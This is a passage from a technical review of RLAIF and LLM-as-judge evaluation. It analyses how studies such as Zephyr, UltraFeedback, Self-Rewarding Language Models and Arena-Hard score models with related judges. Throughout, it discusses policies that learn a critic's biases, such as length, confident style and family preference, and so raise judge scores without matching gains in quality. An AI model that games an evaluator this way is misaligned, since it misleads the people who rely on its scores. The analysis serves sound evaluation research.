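| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's dialogues | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then SFT on the top-scored UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's dialogues, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Final model, with three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |

One epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.42 points, well within its standard error of about 1.2, although Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks. Their description is fair for MT-Bench. The final model gained 0.70 on MT-Bench and 4.95 points on AlpacaEval over the SFT model, and the AlpacaEval gain is about three standard errors.

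The AlpacaEval gain is larger than it looks, because win rates above 85% have little room to improve. On the logistic scale that converts differences in quality into win rates, the same improvement would raise a win rate of 50% to about 62%. GPT-4 apparently also influenced the choice of the final model, since the researchers compared different lengths of training by their MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigns.

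Tunstall and colleagues say their study's main limitation is that it uses GPT-4 as the evaluator, because GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it". But they did not score both the SFT model and the final model with a second judge, so their results can't show how much of the gain depends on using GPT-4 as the judge.

### A second judge for UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues also used GPT-4 in both roles. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and three sets of human preferences, then used it to train UltraLM-13B with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared UltraLM-13B's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and those of GPT-3.5 on two other sets of prompts. Its average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7% after this training.

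Part of that gain comes from scoring ties as zero. On UltraChat, one of the two other sets, wins rose from 38.2% to 64.9%, but much of that increase came from ties, which fell from 34.8% to 15.6%, while losses fell only from 27.0% to 19.5%. If each tie on these two sets counts as half a win, the average gain over the three benchmarks is 12.8 points.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, Cui and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, judge 266 comparisons that people had also judged. The trained model's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 76.1% with Claude and 64.3% with the human annotators. Claude therefore gave the trained model a higher win rate than GPT-4, which had also been its critic. One would expect the opposite if GPT-4's overlapping roles were the main source of the high scores.

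However, this check covers only the score after training. Measuring the gain would also require Claude's verdicts on UltraLM-13B before PPO. Claude's scores would show the same gain as GPT-4's if Claude had also scored the earlier model nine points higher than GPT-4 did, and a smaller gain if the difference had been 15 points.

Cui and colleagues also tested the model on question-answering benchmarks with fixed answers, and its average score rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. These benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training usually changes little. The small rise is therefore compatible with a large gain in helpfulness, but the evidence for that gain still comes from GPT-4.

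### Critics as evaluators in newer studies

*Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of biases in preference-based training, still uses one language model both to label the preference data and to measure win rates. By contrast, the 2026 study of ranking models described earlier kept its two judges separate. These are individual research projects, so they don't show how common either arrangement is among developers.

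### Supervised fine-tuning on the critic's answers

In the Zephyr pipeline, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the stronger GPT-4 judged the responses used for preference training. A gain from preference training might therefore come mostly from using a better model rather than from the training method. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having the critic model write the fine-tuning answers too.

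The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that already included answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 answered the same prompts, which gave three possible teachers. GPT-4 and Claude also served as critics. The models being trained came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

For RLAIF, Sharma and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, had the critic choose the better one, and trained the model on these choices with DPO. They used only 10% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning because Llama 7B improved little when it trained on the rest.

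RLAIF pipelines usually sample both answers in a pair from the model being trained. Sharma and colleagues included the teacher's answer because it led to better models, and they wanted to test AI feedback under favourable conditions. The competing approach was supervised fine-tuning on all the prompts, so both methods learned from the same prompts.

The evaluator was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt to judge training pairs and test answers. On AlpacaEval, it compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. Sharma and colleagues matched the evaluator to the critic so that the preferences rewarded in training would be the ones measured in the test. They also wanted to reduce the risk of overoptimisation, in which a policy gets higher scores from its critic while getting worse by the evaluator's standard.

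### The gain disappears with a stronger teacher

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, RLAIF raised the win rate of most base models by more than 10 points over supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic, which gained much less. This comparison alone would suggest that AI feedback works very well.

Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on the critic's own answers matched or beat the RLAIF models for every base model, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. Sharma and colleagues had expected RLAIF to have the advantage because it trained models on the preferences of the same judge used in the test.

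In a further RLAIF experiment, GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair and also wrote one of the two, as well as the answers for the first 10% of prompts. The full pipeline gave little or no benefit over supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. With Claude in all three roles and Llama 7B as the policy, RLAIF did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

The version published at NeurIPS adds a test with PPO, which trains on new answers that the model generates as it learns. The test used a Mistral model that had first learned from GPT-3.5's answers. Its AlpacaEval win rate changed by −0.9 to 3.4 points across five settings, compared with a gain of 14.4 points from DPO. Sharma and colleagues suggest that PPO's poor result may reflect their limited computing budget, so it's weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

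In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from RLAIF "virtually entirely" to teachers that are weaker than the critic. In their conclusion, they say only that the gains might be an artifact of this mismatch. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since the study covers one kind of task and a few training methods. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a later review, still lists the use of a much stronger critic as a possible explanation for many RLAIF gains.

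The result also doesn't apply directly to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and they may prefer longer or more detailed answers than they would write themselves. For a language model, comparing two answers can cost more than writing one because it has to read both. A developer who can use GPT-4 as a critic may therefore do better to have it write the answers instead.

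### Why imitation could win without judge bias

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a simulation in which the learner chooses among 100 actions. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile of the true reward, while a weak student starts around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The RLAIF policy learns from 500,000 pairs of actions, each labeled by which action has the higher true reward.

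If π_s(a) is the probability with which the student originally chooses action a, and r(a) is the reward learned from the labels, the trained policy chooses that action with a probability proportional to

π_s(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

With β = 0.1, if one action's learned reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e⁵, or about 148. If the student originally chose this action a million times less often than the other, it would still choose it about 6,700 times less often after training. In the simulation, the student improves but remains behind the policy that copied the teacher, because it rarely tries the best actions.

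This simulation has no biased judge, and imitation does better because the teacher's actions are better, so the language-model results could also reflect a real difference in quality. However, the simulation labels only the student's own actions, whereas in the main experiment one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the preference data contained strong answers, so a lack of good examples can't fully explain why DPO added so little.

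The choice of base model mattered more than the source of the training pairs. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs that included answers by the fine-tuned Llama 7B, and trained Llama on pairs that included Mistral's answers.

| Model trained | Win rate with pairs from Llama 7B | Win rate with pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

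Each model's two results differ by 2.6 points, and each result has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Llama barely improved on either set, so training on GPT-4's verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee a much higher score from GPT-4.

Zephyr's results show that an answer GPT-4 rates highly isn't always worth imitating. When Tunstall and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on the top-scored UltraFeedback answers, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell by seven points. Those answers came from a mixture of models, many much weaker than GPT-4, while Sharma and colleagues' strong baseline learned from GPT-4 alone.

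### No run separates the critic from the evaluator

Sharma and colleagues write that the gains from RLAIF vary with the critic and with how the models are tested. But because the critic and evaluator always changed together, their results can't show which of the two caused the variation. The table lists the combinations they reported.

| Policy | GPT-4 as evaluator | Claude as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
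| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | Reported | Reported |
| RLAIF with GPT-4 as critic | Reported | Not reported |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | Reported | Not reported |
| RLAIF with Claude as critic | Not reported | Reported |
| SFT on Claude's answers | Not reported | Reported |

The missing combinations would have been cheap to test because the models already existed. Let G be GPT-4's score for a policy and C be Claude's. Let P_G be the RLAIF policy trained with GPT-4 as critic, and P_C the matching policy trained with Claude. A useful measure of overlap would be

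[G(P_G) − G(P_C)] − [C(P_G) − C(P_C)].

If GPT-4's policy is simply better, both evaluators will prefer it by the same amount and the result will be zero. A positive result means that each policy does relatively better with its own critic as evaluator. As with the preference leakage score, this would show that the judges disagree but not which one is wrong.

The results for Claude repeat those for GPT-4, so the pattern is less likely to come from something peculiar to GPT-4. Bias from the overlap in roles is still possible, because Claude was judging models that had learned from its own answers or verdicts.

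### Quality and bonus in a reported gain

The DBG score treats a judge's score as quality plus a bias. Applied to a whole model M scored by judge J, this gives

S_J(M) = Q(M) + B_J(M).

Q(M) is the score the model deserves for its quality, and B_J(M) is the judge's bonus, which can be negative. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly writes the reward in RLAIF as a true reward plus a bias term for preferences for traits such as wordiness or confidence.

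If a training method turns model M₀ into M₁, the reported gain is

S_J(M₁) − S_J(M₀) = [Q(M₁) − Q(M₀)] + [B_J(M₁) − B_J(M₀)].

The measured gain is therefore the change in quality plus the change in the judge's bonus. If the judge adds five points to both models' scores, the gain is still correct even though both scores are too high. Overlap between the roles matters when training changes the size of the bonus.

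Training on a judge's verdicts could easily teach a model the judge's biases. As the survey explains, the training algorithm receives only the total reward and can't separate the bias from the true reward. If the critic rewards confident answers whether or not they are accurate, the policy will learn to sound more confident. If the same model is also the evaluator, it will reward that confidence again, while a different evaluator may not.

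Suppose a model's win rate rises from 30% before training to 42% after it according to a related judge, and from 28% to 36% according to an outside judge scoring the same answers. The gain is 12 points with the related judge and 8 with the outside judge, so 4 of the 12 points depend on the choice of judge. Those 4 points come from the gap between the judges growing from 2 points to 6, so the 2-point gap that existed before training doesn't affect the comparison.

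It would be wrong to conclude that the true improvement is 8 points, because the outside judge has a bonus of its own. The same invented scores are consistent with very different improvements in quality:

| Change in the outside judge's bonus | Change in quality | Change in the related judge's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |

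In the last row, both judges may like longer answers, and training may have made the answers longer. Using an outside judge removes only the part of the bonus that the two judges don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a reason to expect shared biases. It tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate features such as flattery and padding, and the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The rate is probably lower in ordinary comparisons, because these pairs were designed to expose biases.

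A constant bonus also cancels only roughly when the scores are win rates, because these can't go above 100%. Suppose training raises a model from equal quality with its opponent to one unit better on the logistic scale. With an unbiased judge, its win rate rises from 50.0% to 73.1%, a gain of 23.1 points. With a judge that always adds half a unit to the model's score, it rises from 62.2% to 81.8%, a gain of only 19.5 points.

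If the model instead starts one unit worse than its opponent and becomes equal to it, the biased judge slightly overstates the gain, at 24.5 points instead of 23.1. Against a weak opponent such as text-davinci-003, Zephyr already had a win rate above 85% before DPO, so a constant preference for its style would probably have made the later gain look smaller.

### How overlap could understate RLAIF

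The same reasoning applies to the three main policies in the Sharma study when GPT-4 is the evaluator. One policy imitated GPT-3.5's answers, another did the same but also learned from GPT-4's verdicts, and the third imitated GPT-4's answers. All three have some relation to GPT-4, even the first, since GPT-3.5 comes from the same developer.

GPT-4 may well inflate the score of the third policy, which it taught, more than that of the policy for which it was only the critic, since leakage was much larger after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO in the earlier experiments. If so, the overlap would make RLAIF's gain over the weak baseline look too large and make RLAIF look worse than it is against the strong baseline.

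An invented set of scores shows how this could change the conclusion:

| Policy | Score deserved for quality | GPT-4's bonus | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | 50% | 1 point | 51% |
| RLAIF with GPT-4's verdicts | 62% | 3 points | 65% |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | 60% | 8 points | 68% |

In this example, RLAIF improves on the weak baseline by 12 points, but GPT-4 scores the improvement at 14. RLAIF is also two points better than the strong baseline, but GPT-4 scores it three points worse. A single evaluator with one set of preferences would overstate the first difference and reverse the second.

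This inference is untested, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect is large enough to overturn the study's finding. In the previous section's rough calculation, GPT-4o accounted for only about four points of leakage. GPT-4o is also a later model than the version of GPT-4 that Sharma and colleagues used.

The Mistral results allow a rough comparison. In the PPO experiment, Sharma and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers had an advantage of about 20 points, but their wording leaves unclear whether this is over the GPT-3.5 baseline or over the PPO model. DPO gained 14.4 points over the GPT-3.5 baseline, so the model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers would lead the DPO model by about six points if the advantage is over the baseline, or about nine if it is over the PPO model. A four-point bonus could explain a large part of this lead but probably not all of it.

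The run with GPT-4 as the teacher for both methods is a better test because both policies learned from GPT-4's text. The RLAIF policy imitated GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts and trained on preference pairs that each included another GPT-4 answer. GPT-4 as critic probably preferred that answer most of the time. The two bonuses should therefore be more alike, yet RLAIF still gave little or no benefit. This supports Sharma and colleagues' explanation that the critic's feedback had mainly made up for a weak teacher.

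Even in this run, the bonuses may not be equal. The supervised model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, and in the earlier experiments, leakage increased with the teacher's share of the training data. GPT-4's preference for the model that imitated it more could therefore hide a small real benefit from RLAIF. Human ratings of the two models would help settle this. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), which the next section examines, reports that AI feedback can perform about as well as human feedback.

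## RLAIF gains and leaderboards checked against people

Human ratings can show whether a gain from AI feedback persists when no related model judges the result. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, provides the best evidence of this kind. The critic and the policy both came from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 series, but people rated the final answers.

### AI and human feedback rated by people

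The experiment covered summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful conversational replies and giving harmless ones. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, a small model. For summaries, Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned it on human-written examples. For the other two tasks, they started from an instruction-tuned version. The critic was the much larger PaLM 2 L.

The critic compared pairs of answers from existing datasets of human preferences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer across both orders. They used these labels for classic RLAIF, with a separate reward model. They trained a second policy the same way but with the original human labels, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

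Raters saw a post or conversation with answers from several policies and ranked the answers without ties. For the harmless task, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful. They rated about 6,000 answers to 2,000 prompts, with three raters for each answer. Agreement between raters was 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, adjusted for length |
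|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the harmless task, raters judged 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, 76% of the RLHF model's and 88% of the RLAIF model's. On the other two tasks, the unadjusted differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. The paper's p-values imply a margin of error of roughly two or three points on each win rate, so AI feedback could be slightly better or worse than human feedback.

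Length explains much of the gain on summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT summaries 132, and raters tended to prefer longer ones. When Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length, RLAIF's win rate against SFT fell from 71% to 59%. RLHF's win rate also fell by 12 points, so the problem isn't specific to AI feedback. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method produced a meaningful improvement after the adjustment for length.

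Because people rated the final policies, a preference that only PaLM 2 models share could shape a policy but could not raise its ratings. A language model helped choose the final version of each policy by comparing a few candidates with the SFT model, but it did not contribute to the ratings. The gains are therefore not merely an effect of using a related evaluator, though people and PaLM 2 may share preferences, such as the one for length. The paper reports no PaLM 2 scores for the final policies, so the experiment can't show how much larger the gains would have looked with PaLM 2 as evaluator.

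### A critic no stronger than the policy

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary task using an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy, as the critic. Raters preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large critic (p = 0.07). After the length adjustment, the rate was 59% with either critic.

This is surprising because the small critic was a poor judge. It agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, and it picked the same position in 56% of pairs after the answers were swapped. Averaging over both orders probably helped, since it turns many position-driven verdicts into near-ties and leaves the reward model to learn from the rest.

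In another version, which the paper calls direct RLAIF, the critic scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. With PaLM 2 XS as critic, the trained model beat the SFT model 74% of the time on summaries (65% after the length adjustment) and 66% of the time on helpful replies. For the helpful replies, the critic and the starting policy were exactly the same model.

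That result is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Sharma and colleagues' explanation, in which RLAIF gains come from a critic stronger than the teacher. No stronger model took part in the direct training on helpful replies. The summary results are weaker evidence because the baseline may have been weak. It was trained to imitate human-written reference summaries, and raters preferred the original RLAIF summaries to such references 79% of the time. The study also lacks a policy fine-tuned on the critic's own answers, the baseline that matched or beat RLAIF in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

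*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites the Google study as evidence that RLAIF can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. An experiment newer than Google's, in *RLTHF* (2025), supports this only for summaries. It compared models trained by DPO on GPT-4o's labels with models trained on human labels, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator. On Reddit summaries, the win rates over the SFT model were 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the source of the Google study's two dialogue tasks, they were 49.2% and 55.7%, so GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement over the SFT model. These win rates still come from a language model rather than people, although the evaluator and the labeler have different developers.

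### The same gain according to judges and people

Few of these experiments measure the same gain with both language-model judges and human annotators. One that does is *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), in which four language-model judges and a group of human annotators made blind comparisons between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and its base model.

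| Result for the trained policy | Majority of four judges | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Ties | 23.3% | 40.6% |
| Losses | 13.3% | 8.7% |
| Win rate, ties as half a win | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Win rate, ties excluded | 82.6% | 85.4% |

The judges' win rate is 13 points higher than the annotators', but their loss rate is also higher because they record fewer ties. Counting ties as half a win reduces the gap to 4 points, and excluding ties puts the judges' figure about 3 points below the annotators'. Individual judges' win rates ranged only from 56.7% to 62.0%, so replacing one judge with another would have changed little. The annotators were not experts, the sample was small, and the paper treats the comparison as a check on the direction of the gain.

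*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) provides a larger check, in image generation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and human voters each compared a trained image model with six alternatives, including its base model, and both preferred the trained model every time. The human preference ranged from 95.5% against the weakest alternative to 55.9% against the base model, the comparison closest to a training gain. The agreement is reassuring, but a judge could double the voters' six-point margin above 50% and still pick the same winner.

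### How well AlpacaEval tracks human votes

Developers often defend judge-based leaderboards by citing their correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the highest such correlations. In this version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own.

The judge's preference for long answers made the original leaderboard easy to manipulate. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they told it to be detailed, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they modelled the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to instruction x as

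σ(θ + φ × tanh(L/s) + ψ × γ_x).

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, L is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of L. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. Setting L to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompt changes.

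Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the increase). It also lowered the scores of some preference-trained models that wrote long answers. One small Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, which wrote answers about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

Dubois and colleagues then had three models judge the same answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo therefore scores 50% with every judge, and the table gives the win rates of the other four models.

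| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges put the five models in the same order, and the researchers conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. However, the size of those differences depends heavily on the judge. Claude leads Mistral by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 with Claude and only 2.0 with Mistral.

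Mistral's high score from itself is partly due to general leniency towards GPT-4 Turbo's opponents. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Mistral raised its own win rate by 12.8 points and the other three models' by an average of 6.9. The difference of about 6 points is larger than the 5-point gain on AlpacaEval that Zephyr reported from DPO. GPT-4 Turbo's own score is fixed at 50%, so any self-preference it has as a judge would lower every other model's score instead of raising its own.

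### What a high rank correlation can hide

Correlations such as 0.98 measure whether two lists put models in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places on the two lists.

Suppose 38 models have true scores spaced 1.5 points apart, and a judge scores them all correctly except for one related model in the middle, to which it adds 7 points. That model moves up four places, and the four it passes each drop by one. The squared rank changes sum to 16 + 4 = 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/54,834, or 0.998. If the next model up were 8 points ahead, the order would not change and the correlation would be 1, despite the same 7-point error.

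The correlation can stay high despite a judge's errors because most pairs of models on a long leaderboard differ greatly, and almost any judge can order them. A training paper compares two versions of one model, and its reported gain depends on the size of the score difference, which a ranking does not record. If the 7 extra points appeared only after training, the paper would overstate the gain by 7 points.

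Something similar happens with real data. In a case study of early Chatbot Arena models, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a ranking that had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one but put GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models, although most people considered GPT-4 the best. A benchmark can also correlate highly with human rankings without separating similar models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena across 20 models, but its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of the model pairs.

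Agreement on single verdicts is also much lower than the correlation between rankings. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with the votes of Chatbot Arena users. When both picked a winner, they chose the same answer 2,298 times and opposite answers 1,102 times, so they agreed in 68% of these cases.

### Arena-Hard's checks for self-preference

Tianle Li and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. They reported 98.6% agreement with human rankings after adjusting both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for length and formatting. Without the adjustment, the rank correlation depended heavily on the judge. It was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

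To check for favouritism, the researchers compared each model's rank under the judge with its rank among human voters. GPT-4 Turbo placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places too high and four Claude models 0.8 places too low. When its verdicts were combined with Gemini's, the OpenAI models averaged 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.4 too high. These shifts are small, but as with the comparison of Vicuna's ranks, a few whole-number places can't reveal an error of several points. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked first on both lists, so bias could not have raised its rank.

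The problem looked more serious in version 2 of the benchmark, which consists mainly of programming and mathematics. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that the top seven models were all from OpenAI when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena ranked these two models 1st and 34th in September 2025. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, it ranked two OpenAI models above itself.

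*RLBFF* attributes GPT-4.1's ranking to severe self-preference, but family preference is a better name, since most of the favoured models are other OpenAI models. Some of the difference may also be real, because public votes cover many kinds of request and the two models could be closer on hard programming problems. However, the choice of questions alone can't easily explain a difference of 33 places. Gemini could also overrate its own answers even while ranking two rivals above itself. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the benchmark's documentation now lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

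Other leaderboards vary in the same way. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), Llama 3 70B as the only judge ranked itself first and the related Llama 3.3 70B second, while a large pool of judges produced a ranking that correlated 95% with Chatbot Arena. In *FullFront* (2025), a benchmark for building web pages, by contrast, all four judges ranked the models in the same order as human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored its own work 0.84 points below the human score, and it marked down GPT-5 (0.83) and Gemini (0.86) by almost the same amount. These nearly equal deductions are better evidence of fairness than the matching ranks, because they show that Claude gave itself no extra points.

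Newer models may also be harder to rank. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tests how the choice of fixed opponent affects judge-based rankings. It finds an average Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.48, which means the two rankings agree on the order of 74% of pairs of models on average. The 2024 Arena-Hard study reported 0.80, or 90% of pairs. The two studies cover different models, so the drop could reflect closer competition between models as much as worse judging.

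### Style against measured quality

Even perfect agreement with human votes would not show that a judge rewards better answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judges with benchmarks that have fixed correct answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such benchmarks. Correlations from eight models are very uncertain. A true value of 0.8 could easily produce a measured 0.5, so the paper's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong.

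Their training results are more informative. They applied DPO with the UltraFeedback labels to three versions of Llama 3 8B, each supervised fine-tuned on a different dataset, and measured the change on Arena-Hard and 19 other benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data before DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
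| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

DPO raised the judge's score and lowered measured knowledge in every case. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer. GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback answers and GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, so the critic and the evaluator came from the same family. Some of the gain in the last column could come from that overlap, and some could be a real improvement in helpfulness, which tests of knowledge and safety don't measure. The experiment has no second judge to separate the two.

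Feuer and colleagues suspect that the judges mainly reward style. They asked four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness along with overall quality. Across the models, the overall rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. A judge that likes an answer overall may rate its style highly for that reason, so these figures don't measure how much each quality counts toward the overall rating.

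In a second experiment, the researchers altered one important fact in each of the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and shortening them as much as possible lowered it by 63%. These changes aren't of equal size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error only one, and a stronger judge might have caught more of the errors. But a score that drops so little when every answer contains a serious mistake is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

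Style can also raise a score without any training. When Tianle Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. Training a model only to write longer answers could therefore produce a nine-point gain, which might well appear even with a judge unrelated to the critic.

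Human raters have similar preferences. In the Google experiment, adjusting for length removed more than half of the lead that people gave the trained summary models. Chatbot Arena also offers a ranking adjusted for length and formatting because both influence voters, length most of all. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, its unadjusted ranking correlated at only 0.65 to 0.68 with the two fixed-answer collections. A judge that agrees closely with such voters may have learned what makes an answer good or only what makes it attractive, and distinguishing the two requires questions with checked answers.

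## Policies trained against one judge and scored by another

Training on a critic's verdicts can widen small gaps between what the critic prefers and what makes an answer good. A second judge's scores may or may not reveal these wider gaps. The policy and critic overlap most when the same model serves as both.

### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of five. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the newly trained model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

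GPT-4 was the main evaluator. In direct comparisons on 256 prompts, the second model won 55.5% and lost 11.7% against the first, with the rest tied. The third model won 47.7% and lost 12.5% against the second.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Answer length relative to the first model | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
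| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 was neither the teacher nor the critic, so these gains can't come from the judge overlap found in Zephyr and UltraFeedback. Self-preference is also an unlikely cause, because the model wrote both answers in every training pair.

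Answer length is the obvious possible explanation, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. The model's scoring prompt rewarded comprehensive answers, and the third model's answers were more than twice as long as the first's. This version of AlpacaEval did not adjust for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores on questions with fixed answers to training prompts that had little to do with the skills those questions test.

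Three of the paper's authors also compared each model's answers with those of an ordinary fine-tuned baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Later models had a larger advantage, which supports the direction of the gain. But a win rate on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the authors could have guessed an answer's round from its length. The experiment ran for only three rounds, and the paper leaves open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

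### What repetition can amplify

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version of the loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. This makes familiarity the whole reward. Suppose that each round fully optimises this reward with the usual penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the current policy π. The new probability of answer y to prompt x is then proportional to

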